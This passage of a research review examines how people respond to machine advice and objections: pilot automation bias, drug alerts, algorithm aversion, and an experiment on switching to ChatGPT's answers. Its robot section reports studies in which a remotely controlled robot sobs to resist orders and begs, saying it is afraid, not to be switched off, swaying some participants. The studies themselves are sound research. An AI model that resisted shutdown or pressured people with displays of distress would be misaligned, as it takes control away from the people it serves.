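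If that is right, reminding people to look should have helped, but it mostly didn't. In another simulator experiment, with 144 students, three interventions made no measurable difference: adding a second crew member, telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error, which addressed their own habits and not their theory of the machine, was more effective. It cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

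Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with electronic displays through simulated flights and tried to make some feel more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that confirmed the automation's message, although those cues had never appeared. People asked afterwards why they followed a machine may therefore cite evidence they never had.

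### Alerts that doctors override

By contrast, clinicians override most of the alerts that hospital software gives them about drugs that may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8 per cent. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90 per cent. If we treat each alert as a disagreement, clinicians switch roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in the population experiment.

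Clinicians may be right to override these alerts, because many of them may be like the carburettor light. The publisher Pharmaceutical Press describes a study in which only 28 of an emergency department's 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90 per cent of the alerts, and the researchers judged their response to be right in most cases. Somebody who overrode all 382 would have been right 93 per cent of the time, but would have dismissed all 28 appropriate ones.

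The rate of inappropriate overrides seems to vary widely, from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts because there are too many or because too few are relevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. This is an especially harmful form of the cry-wolf effect, because someone overriding out of habit no longer reads alerts closely enough to notice a different one. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), who reviewed earlier systematic reviews, point out that researchers have poorly defined the criteria for alert fatigue. If researchers infer fatigue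 from a high override rate, they can't also use it to explain that rate.

Some clinicians do distinguish between alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4 per cent (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Presumably they took the earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. Whether or not that was a good reason, they were weighing the alert against something they knew, not clicking through out of fatigue.

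The form of an alert also matters. At a specialist hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, "mandatory" alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, "warning" alerts 54 per cent, and "reminder" alerts 1 per cent. The mandatory alerts probably left doctors little choice, so these figures don't measure how persuasive the label itself was.

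None of these studies shows what clinicians think an alert is. Many software systems prompt users for a reason when they override an alert, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common entries, such as "Will monitor", reveal little. A clinician might hold the prewritten-script theory and treat an alert as boilerplate. That theory is close to the truth for many alerts, but a prewritten alert can still apply to the patient in question.

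### Robots that ask people to stop

Unlike a drug alert, which makes a claim about the world, a protesting robot may only express a wish. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz had students at Tufts University give spoken orders to Nao, a small humanoid robot secretly controlled by an experimenter, to knock down towers of aluminium cans. Before the task began, the robot placed the last can on a red tower and said it was very proud of the tower. The students needed to topple only one of the three towers, but their instructions said that toppling more would test the robot better.

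When a student ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, it objected that it had just built the tower. If the student repeated the order, the robot said that it had worked really hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no!", then knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it obeyed, walking slowly with its head down.

All ten students whose robot did not protest knocked the red tower down, while four of the ten who heard the protests spared it. In a second experiment, eight of 13 spared it (the paper's discussion implies seven). In a third, a different robot protested on the builder's behalf, and seven of 14 students spared the tower. The groups were small, but the protests evidently changed what some people did.

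The robot didn't need to look human or speak aloud to sway some people. In Briggs, Gessell and colleagues' *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), four of 13 students spared the tower when a humanoid robot protested, and three of 14 did when the robot was a customised iRobot Create, a wheeled machine with no human shape. *When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, compared spoken protests with text on a laptop screen. Eight of 21 students gave way to speech and 11 of 21 to text, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers assigned people by the day they came rather than individually at random. The robot also knelt with its head in its hands in both conditions, so the text came with gestures that a chatbot can't make.

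Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested a robot's plea for itself. In a German laboratory, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a Nao robot. The robot told jokes and talked about its preferences with some participants and kept to the task with others. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and begged them not to.

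Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on (30 per cent), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2 per cent). Whether the robot had been sociable beforehand did not significantly affect this choice. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the plea waited 10 seconds on average, against 4.7 for the others. They waited longest when the robot had not been sociable, perhaps because the outburst was then harder to understand.

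Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. Six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. A 21-year-old man said that a good person does not want to put anyone or anything in a position to experience fear.

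Feeling sorry for a robot doesn't always stop people from hurting it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Many showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went on to give it the maximum shock. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes more recent experiments at Radboud University, which found that people felt guiltier about shaking a robot when it cried or made sad eyes.

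### Beliefs about the robot's mind

Briggs and Scheutz warn against assuming that people give way to a robot because they believe it has feelings. A person can respond to a robot as they would to a human, or feel uneasy when it sobs, without believing that it is distressed. Students who heard the protests were much less comfortable giving the order than those who did not (5.0 against 8.5 on a nine-point scale), but those who spared the tower were not measurably more uncomfortable than those who had it knocked down.

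The researchers measured students' beliefs about the robot's mind, but these were poor predictors of who would spare the tower. In the experiment with 13 students, those who spared it rated the robot 6.1 on a nine-point scale from remotely controlled to autonomous, while the rest rated it 3.0. Other questions, such as whether it seemed more like a human or a computer, did not separate the two groups. When a different robot protested, students thought it more autonomous overall, but they didn't spare the tower significantly more often, and autonomy ratings no longer predicted who gave way among these students. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* also found no significant link between sparing the tower and how much agency students attributed to the robot.

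In that experiment, students' choices were more closely related to their beliefs about the robot's job. Those who had the robot knock down the tower mostly thought it was "supposed to" do so (7.7 out of 9), while those who spared the tower mostly did not (3.9). Some students thought the robot had feelings of its own and should obey anyway. But the students answered after choosing, so they may have adjusted their view of the robot's duties to fit what they had done.

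Horstmann and colleagues asked participants how alive, intelligent and human-like the robot seemed, but analysed only their ratings of how likeable it was, which did not explain how long they hesitated. They suggest that the plea made the robot seem to have a will, which fits the reasons people gave but remains an inference. An earlier experiment by Bartneck and others, described in the paper, gives a better clue about intelligence: people hesitated three times as long to switch off a robot that had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during a game. Bartneck's team linked the hesitation to how alive the robot seemed.

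### A record and a plea

People sometimes fail to check an alarm or dismiss it out of habit, but they can judge it by its record. A robot's plea works partly by making people feel obliged, which it can do whether or not the robot is right. The tower experiments had no correct answer, so the researchers could count how many people gave in but could not measure how well they told right objections from wrong ones.

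Suppose a hospital robot objects to fetching a drug because it calculates that the dose is too high. If its sobbing makes four in ten nurses give way, just as many will give way when the robot has miscalculated. By the earlier formula, the sobbing then improves decisions only if the robot is right about doses more often than the nurses are.

The tower experiments do not show how much of the effect came from obligation. The robot both sobbed and gave a reason, that it had just built the tower, and none of the experiments kept the reason while removing the display of distress. In the written condition of *When Robots Object*, ten of the 11 students who spared the tower cited the robot's reluctance and only one cited its crying posture. A student in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* who had rated the robot low on agency gave up after concluding from its refusals that another order would be useless: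 "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower." The student did not mention guilt.

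## Forecasters who saw an algorithm make mistakes

People often misjudge a forecasting algorithm's record. Even the best available forecaster may be wrong most of the time, and someone who sees it fail may go back to a worse one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey use the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

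### Betting on the model or on yourself

In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had 361 people act as university admissions officers. Participants read real MBA applications, with details such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which each applicant had later ranked among their classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model for the same task from the same kind of information.

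The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results. A third made forecasts and saw the model's too, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had ten forecasts to make for money, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth paid a dollar. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

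Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. Yet most people who had seen the model make forecasts chose their own. People who had not seen its forecasts chose the model much more often. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between them and the people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own.

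The earnings also show that a better forecaster can still miss most of the time. A model that earns $1.78 lands within five percentiles fewer than two times in ten, so anyone who watched it for 15 rounds would typically have seen it miss about 12 times, and would have missed about 13 times themselves. The model had a lower average error than 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts, so the other 29 had some reason to prefer their own. But even those 61 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast.

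The model's advantage was clearer in two online studies, where participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice the size of the model's. Participants made one paid forecast, earning a dollar if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank they were off. In the larger study, with 1,036 people, seeing how both forecasters performed lowered the share who chose the model by about 15 percentage points. This drop may have been smaller than in the MBA study because the model's advantage was easier to see, but the studies also differed in other ways. In the smaller study, with 410 people, the drop was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

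Unlike in the population experiment, participants committed to one forecaster in advance, so they could not follow the model on some cases and overrule it on others. The best they could do was pick whichever forecaster was better on average.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

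People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from a person. The label had a similar effect on predictions of the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers in the field tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment, on average they wrongly expected people to favour the human advice.

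Because the advice was identical, its quality can't explain the difference. Logg and colleagues varied what people thought the source was, but not their theories of how it worked. When they asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42 per cent described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26 per cent described a step-by-step procedure, so most were thinking of something closer to a calculator than a thinking machine.

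People who favour an algorithm's advice over a person's may still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314. By the researchers' benchmark, participants should have moved halfway towards the person's advice and all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24 per cent of the way towards the person's advice and 34 per cent towards the algorithm's, so they fell much further short of the benchmark with the algorithm.

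Experts were an exception. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in American national security, using questions such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When it was, the public's forecasts ended up more accurate than the professionals'. But this comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor. It gave a 12 per cent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December, so ignoring that advice did not make an expert's forecast less accurate.

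People were also less likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and had 403 people choose before seeing anyone's results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the model, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own.

### Seen errors and one's own judgement

The two sets of findings are mostly consistent. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Neither had the control groups in the earlier studies, who either preferred the model or were about evenly split. People seem to start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after watching it make mistakes.

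Confidence in their own judgement also makes people less likely to choose an algorithm, whether or not they have seen it err. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants chose the model less often than those with stricter targets. The easier target had made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model.

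But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model err were again less likely to choose the model's. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot has their own answer and may well have caught the chatbot in a mistake before, so overconfidence and having seen that mistake can both push them towards rejecting it.

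### Whether one mistake looks permanent

In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests why an error might reduce people's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. If people assume that algorithms follow simple, fixed rules and can't learn, they may take a single error as a sign that the rule is bad and will stay bad. They can explain a person's error in other ways and hope that the person will improve.

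Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did hold beliefs of this kind. They compared the model with a human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). The average ratings in four studies ranged from 2.1 to 2.5 for weighing information consistently and from 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes. But participants gave these ratings after they had chosen a forecaster, and the paper does not relate the ratings to the choices, so it does not show that these beliefs led anyone to abandon the model. Researchers could test this directly by telling some people that the model learns from its errors and checking whether they are more willing than others to keep using it after seeing it make mistakes.

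The design of the studies also counts against the explanation. The ability to learn helps only when people get feedback and have time to use it. Participants received no feedback during the ten paid MBA forecasts, and the airline forecasters made only one paid forecast. Believing that humans improve therefore gave participants little reason to choose a human's forecasts over the model's, unless they thought practice had already taught them what they needed.

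In the larger airline study, the control group guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and that they would rank 17 perfectly themselves. The real figures were about 6 and 2. People who had watched only the model guessed 15 for it, and people who had seen only their own results guessed 8 for themselves. Both guesses were about half the control group's and closer to the truth, so on this measure people judged themselves as harshly as they judged the model.

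Seeing the model perform made people overestimate its average error even more. The control group expected the model to be off by 5.1 ranks, while those who had seen both forecasters expected 6.5. The actual error was about 4.4. Those who had seen both still expected the model to beat them. They expected their own forecasts to be off by 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right.

Beliefs about accuracy can't explain all of the choices, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later suggested that people accept a higher risk of a very bad human forecast for a better chance of a very good one. That explanation doesn't fit well with the airline study, in which people thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right.

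In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same team, people used an imperfect algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They may have wanted to correct a flaw they thought was permanent, or they may just have liked having some control.

### Theories of machine

Logg and colleagues use the term "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about how algorithmic and human judgement differ. The name echoes theory of mind, psychologists' term for how people work out what others think and intend. The beliefs can be about what information an algorithm uses, how it processes that information, or how good the result is. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports a belief about the process. People in two studies judged that reason drives an AI's decisions and emotion drives a human's.

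A theory of machine is narrower than a folk theory because it always compares machines with people. In *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence*, Rebholz argues that this comparison leaves out the differences people see between algorithms. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls the revised version, published in 2026, Theory of Machine 2.0. It notes that users choose among systems with different abilities, since some systems only generate text and others can search for information.

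The revision affects what people conclude from an error. If a chatbot invents a reference, someone with one theory for all AI may also lose trust in a program that reads X-rays, while someone who tells systems apart will lose trust only in that chatbot, or perhaps only in the version they were using. Telling systems apart is usually more sensible, but it can mislead people when two chatbots with different names share a fault. Rebholz proposes an agenda for research and does not test how far people's distrust spreads. However, participants in Rebholz's experiment on ChatGPT's explanations did give less weight to advice when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor.

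### Forgiving a machine that seems human

If people forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's, they might also forgive a machine that resembles a human. *Almost Human* (2016), by de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, describes three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents fell less, which the researchers call trust resilience. This effect was stronger when people were more uncertain.

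When the agents behaved the way people do when trying to regain trust, the differences between them largely disappeared. This fits the idea that people see a machine's mistakes as a permanent defect, because a machine that appears to make amends may also seem able to improve. But the researchers varied the agents' appearance and behavior, not people's beliefs about whether the agents could learn, so this link is an inference.

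Slower loss of trust helps when the machine is still the better judge. Trust resilience would have earned the MBA forecasters money, because the model they abandoned was no worse than before. But in de Visser and colleagues' experiments the advice was deteriorating, and people who kept their trust were slower to notice. People can't tell from a friendly face whether a model is still accurate. In the earlier example, a person raised their accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent by switching at random in half of their disagreements with a better model. If that model's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent and they go on switching as before, their own falls to 65 per cent, below the 70 per cent they would score alone.

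### When disagreement looks like a mistake

The MBA and airline forecasters knew when the model had erred because the researchers showed them the right answers. A person who asks a chatbot a question often has no right answer to compare with its reply. If they feel sure of their own answer, they may count the model's disagreement as an error.

This is not a foolish way to judge an adviser. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains why agreement can stand in for accuracy when people get no feedback. On a question with two options, a person and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and *h* and *a* again stand for how often each is right, then

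agreement rate = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *h*) + (2*h* − 1)*a*

If a person does better than chance, a more accurate adviser will agree with them more often, but agreement is a weak sign of accuracy. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with a 90 per cent accurate adviser on 66 per cent of questions, and with a 60 per cent accurate one on 54 per cent. A 30-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a 12-point difference in agreement.

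A single disagreement can justify a large loss of trust in a model only if the person's confidence in their own answer is deserved. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or poor (right 60 per cent of the time), and it contradicts them on a question they feel 95 per cent sure about. If they are right on 95 per cent of such questions, a good model will contradict them on 14 per cent of them and a poor one on 41 per cent, so the chance that the model is good falls from 50 to about 25 per cent. But if they are right on only 60 per cent of such questions, the figures are 42 and 48 per cent, and the chance should fall only to about 47 per cent. Most of their loss of trust would then come from overconfidence.

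Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge models this way in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Their 301 online participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer, without learning who was right. The first 20 cases were ones that an earlier group had felt confident about and mostly agreed on, although the majority was wrong about six.

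The researchers set the model's answers to match the majority's on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these cases, depending on the participant's group. In every group, the model was right on 14 of the 20. Everyone then saw the same ten harder cases with the same advice. The more the model had agreed with participants earlier, the more often they switched to its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated the model as more accurate, competent, reliable and easy to understand when it had agreed with them more.

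A model that always agreed with the majority was right on 14 cases only because the majority was, and it repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The model that agreed least got those six cases right but was wrong on six others that the majority had answered correctly. In the confident cases it would have helped as often as it misled. Participants could see that it kept contradicting them, but they had no way of knowing when it was helping.

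Lu and Yin varied the model's agreement with people and measured how good people thought it was, but didn't ask how they thought it worked. Results from another of their experiments suggest that people may have had a folk theory. In that experiment, they varied whether people felt confident about the cases on which the model agreed or disagreed with them. When the model agreed with people on cases they were sure about, they relied on it less if it disagreed with them on other cases they were sure about. Their confidence about the disagreements made no measurable difference when they were unsure about the cases on which the model agreed with them.

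Lu and Yin suggest that people may treat a confident disagreement as an "obvious mistake". Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had rated models better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes, so a model that seems to make one may fall short of what people expect of a machine. Neither team tested this connection. Lu and Yin based their result on 308 of their 402 participants, selected afterwards to even out the levels of agreement.

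People who overrate their own ability are especially likely to misread disagreement in this way. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju argue in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) that this illusion of competence can stop people from relying on AI appropriately.

In another of Lu and Yin's experiments, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. They then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect. Similarly, in a separate experiment with an AI prediction tool, agreement made people more confident in their predictions only when they did not learn the outcomes.

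Among Lu and Yin's participants who learned that the model was 80 per cent accurate, those it had often contradicted seemed to follow it slightly more than those it had mostly agreed with, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves because they knew that the model was usually right and that it had often disagreed with them.

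## An experiment in which ChatGPT contradicted people's answers

Lu and Yin recorded how often people followed a model that contradicted them, but did not ask what they thought the model was. Colombatto and colleagues recorded both in the population experiment, so it is the most direct test so far of whether people's folk theories are related to how much they heed a model. They ran it in July and August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and both chatbots and people's ideas about them may have changed since.

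The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and stratified the sample by age and gender to match the census. They excluded 90, mostly for too often failing to report which country ChatGPT had just chosen. The other 410 each answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. All the countries had between 25 and 500 million people, which ruled out India and China. The choices attributed to ChatGPT came with no explanation, and participants never found out which answers were right.

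The advice attributed to ChatGPT came from ten people who had answered the same kind of question for an earlier project, which Colombatto and Fleming (2026) describe in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. Each participant saw the answers of one of these ten people.

Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100, either before or after this task, with the order randomised. The average rating was 59 for the ten states related to intelligence and 12 for the ten related to experience. Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and 43 per cent gave the lowest possible score.

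The researchers measured folk theories but did not try to change them. Their intelligence score doesn't distinguish between the theory that ChatGPT looks answers up and the theory that it reasons. Someone who pictures a database can rate ChatGPT highly for memory and knowing, and someone who thinks it works things out can rate it highly for those and for reasoning too. This matters little for trivia questions, since both theories predict that people will defer to ChatGPT.

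### Intelligence, feelings and switching

The advice contradicted participants on 38.57 per cent of the questions, or about 15 of the 40, and they switched their answers in 58.30 per cent of those cases. Over the first 20 questions, the average switch rate was 57 per cent with a standard deviation of 37 points, which suggests that many participants switched nearly every time or hardly at all.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how the switch rate varied with each rating while holding the other constant. The coefficient for intelligence was 0.31, meaning that among people who credited ChatGPT with little feeling, as most did, an intelligence rating ten points higher went with a switch rate about 3 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.6). Two such people whose intelligence ratings were 50 points apart would differ by about 15 percentage points, or two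 to three switches over the session. This difference is noticeable, but most of the variation between participants must have come from something else.

The coefficient for experience was −1.04, so people who credited ChatGPT with more feeling switched less often than others who thought it equally intelligent. This figure may exaggerate the effect of experience relative to that of intelligence, because the regression also includes a term for the two ratings combined. Unless the researchers centred the ratings first, −1.04 applies only to someone who gave ChatGPT no credit for intelligence. The combined term was 0.01, so for someone who gave the average intelligence rating of 59, the coefficient for experience would be about −0.45, though rounding makes this estimate very imprecise. In a second model, which predicted each decision separately, the coefficients were almost equal and opposite,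 at 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience.

The researchers analysed the first 200 participants, found the result for consciousness unclear, and recruited more. Adding participants after checking the results makes ordinary significance tests less trustworthy, so it helps that the researchers also report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The Bayes factor for including intelligence in the model was 635, meaning that the data raised the odds that it belongs there 635-fold. For experience it was 108, although the ordinary test only just reached significance (p = 0.042).

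Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had a slight negative correlation with switching answers (−0.10). The Bayes factor for a positive correlation was 0.02, so the data were about 50 times more likely under no correlation than under a positive one. The evidence on a negative correlation is much weaker. A test that allowed for a correlation in either direction gave a Bayes factor of 0.47, so the data were only about twice as likely under no correlation. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were evidently no more willing to believe its answers about populations, and they may have been slightly less willing.

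Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take capacities such as knowledge and memory as signs that a system will be accurate, while a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased. Ratings of consciousness rose with ratings of both experience and intelligence, so the two opposite associations may have largely cancelled out. The suggestion about knowledge and memory is plausible, but the one about emotions is a guess, because nobody asked participants whether they expected an emotional ChatGPT to be worse at geography. The researchers also note that a capacity for emotion may count in an adviser's favour on personal matters.

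### Stated trust and actual switching

At the end of the session, participants said how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice. Their switch rates correlated 0.58 with trust in its advice on the countries and 0.41 with trust in its advice generally, which correspond to about a third and a sixth of the variation in switching. Even the higher correlation may be inflated, because people who had just switched 12 times would have found it hard to say that they didn't trust the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a similar correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI. But it also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups, so differences between the groups may have produced the overall figure.

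People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25, with a Bayes factor of about 44,000), but they didn't switch to its answers more often when it disagreed with them. A survey that measured only stated trust would have suggested that believing in machine consciousness makes people defer to machines.

This may be because some people push every slider further to the right than others do, which would produce a correlation between any two ratings. That habit doesn't affect whether people press a key to change an answer.

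People can also follow an adviser they say they distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment with 123 students, some received wrong advice four times in a row and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, chosen because they were unsure of it, 61 per cent of them still ended up with the adviser's answer. Afterwards, these students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of students would have switched on such questions by chance, because they had so little confidence in their first answers, so the adviser's influence was smaller than the 61 per cent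 figure suggests.

A third study is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser nearly a full standard deviation more trustworthy than those who discussed it with a person did. Yet the two groups gave similar amounts, £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT and £28.30 after talking to a person. But when advisers named a sum, ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended almost the same one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average), so greater trust in ChatGPT had little chance to produce a difference. ChatGPT also never openly challenged anyone's plan, so participants had almost no disagreement to heed.

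### Why switching could not pay

By the earlier formula, the advice in the population experiment was right in about half of the disagreements, so switching was on average as likely to give a wrong answer as a right one. The advice was 62.48 per cent accurate and the first answers 62.70 per cent, so participants could expect nearly the same score whether they always switched or never did. Final accuracy was 63.08 per cent. The Bayes factor for a change from the first answers was 0.08, which means the data were about 12 times more likely if accuracy had not changed than if it had.

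Participants could have scored far higher by choosing better when to switch. The averages imply that the advice was right and the participant wrong on about 19.2 per cent of questions, and the reverse on about 19.4 per cent. Someone who always switched to correct advice and never abandoned a correct answer would have scored about 82 per cent.

The same averages give a rough idea of how well people chose when to switch. They switched on 22.5 per cent of all questions and gained 0.4 points of accuracy, so they must have switched to a right answer on about 11.4 per cent of all questions and to a wrong one on about 11.1 per cent. They therefore switched roughly 60 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, which puts discrimination, the difference between the two rates, at about 2.6 points. Given the uncertainty in the accuracy gain, it could have been anywhere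 from about −2 to 7.

People can do better than this when they have some sense of their own mistakes. In one of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, 52 people looked for a faint striped pattern in visual noise and then saw advice from either a computer algorithm or another person. They switched in 29.5 per cent of disagreements, and their odds of switching were about 2.7 times as high when their first answer was wrong. They also switched to the algorithm's answer more readily than to the person's, although both were equally accurate. Unlike the participants in the population experiment, they regularly learned how accurate their final answers had been.

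The experiment shows who switches to ChatGPT's answer when it disagrees with them. It cannot show whether crediting a model with reasoning leads to better decisions, because the advice was too poor for switching more often to help. Someone could use the published raw data to check whether people who thought ChatGPT more intelligent were better or worse than others at choosing when to switch. With about 15 disagreements per person, the check would detect only a fairly large difference.

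It would also be unfair to call participants gullible. They believed that ChatGPT was advising them, and the number of disagreements gave them no reason to doubt its advice. If an adviser were right 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent of the participant's, it would be right where the participant was wrong on 35.4 per cent of questions and wrong where the participant was right on 3.1 per cent. It would therefore contradict participants on 38.6 per cent of questions, just as the real advice did, but it would be right in 92 per cent of those disagreements instead of half. The real advice disagreed with participants less often than its accuracy would suggest because the people who supplied it tended to make the same mistakes as participants.

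With that adviser, a high opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence would have helped participants. A switch rate 15 points higher would have raised their accuracy by about five points, even if they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The value of the belief depends on the model, and a chatbot that can look up population figures should be much closer in accuracy to the 95 per cent adviser than to the ten people whose answers participants saw.

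### Other explanations for the link

The association between intelligence ratings and switching does not show that one caused the other. People who trust technology in general may rate ChatGPT as intelligent and also follow it, without thinking much about what it is. Statistically adjusting for general trust would not resolve this, because believing that ChatGPT is intelligent may increase that trust, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect in question. People who know little geography might also be more impressed by ChatGPT and more willing to abandon their answers, but the experiment did not record how sure participants were of their answers.

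Switching to ChatGPT's answer could also have led people to rate it as more intelligent. The tasks came in random order, which allows a partial check. Intelligence ratings averaged 60.3 among people who did the advice task first and 58.5 among those who did the ratings first, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference. Seeing the advice evidently did little to change the average opinion of ChatGPT.

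The negative association with experience is the less reliable of the two. If some people push every slider to the right, the habit will be easiest to see in their experience ratings, because most others gave ChatGPT almost no credit for feelings. Their intelligence ratings will also be too high. A regression can then give experience a negative coefficient to correct for the inflated intelligence ratings, even if beliefs about feelings have no effect on switching. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because consciousness ratings had a slightly negative correlation with switching even without that adjustment.

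Differences between users may also explain part of this pattern. People who used companion apps such as Replika more often thought ChatGPT was more conscious and also switched less, by about 2.3 percentage points for each step on an eight-step frequency scale. People who used voice assistants such as Siri more often switched more, by about 3 points per step. How often people used chatbots like ChatGPT had no clear link with switching.

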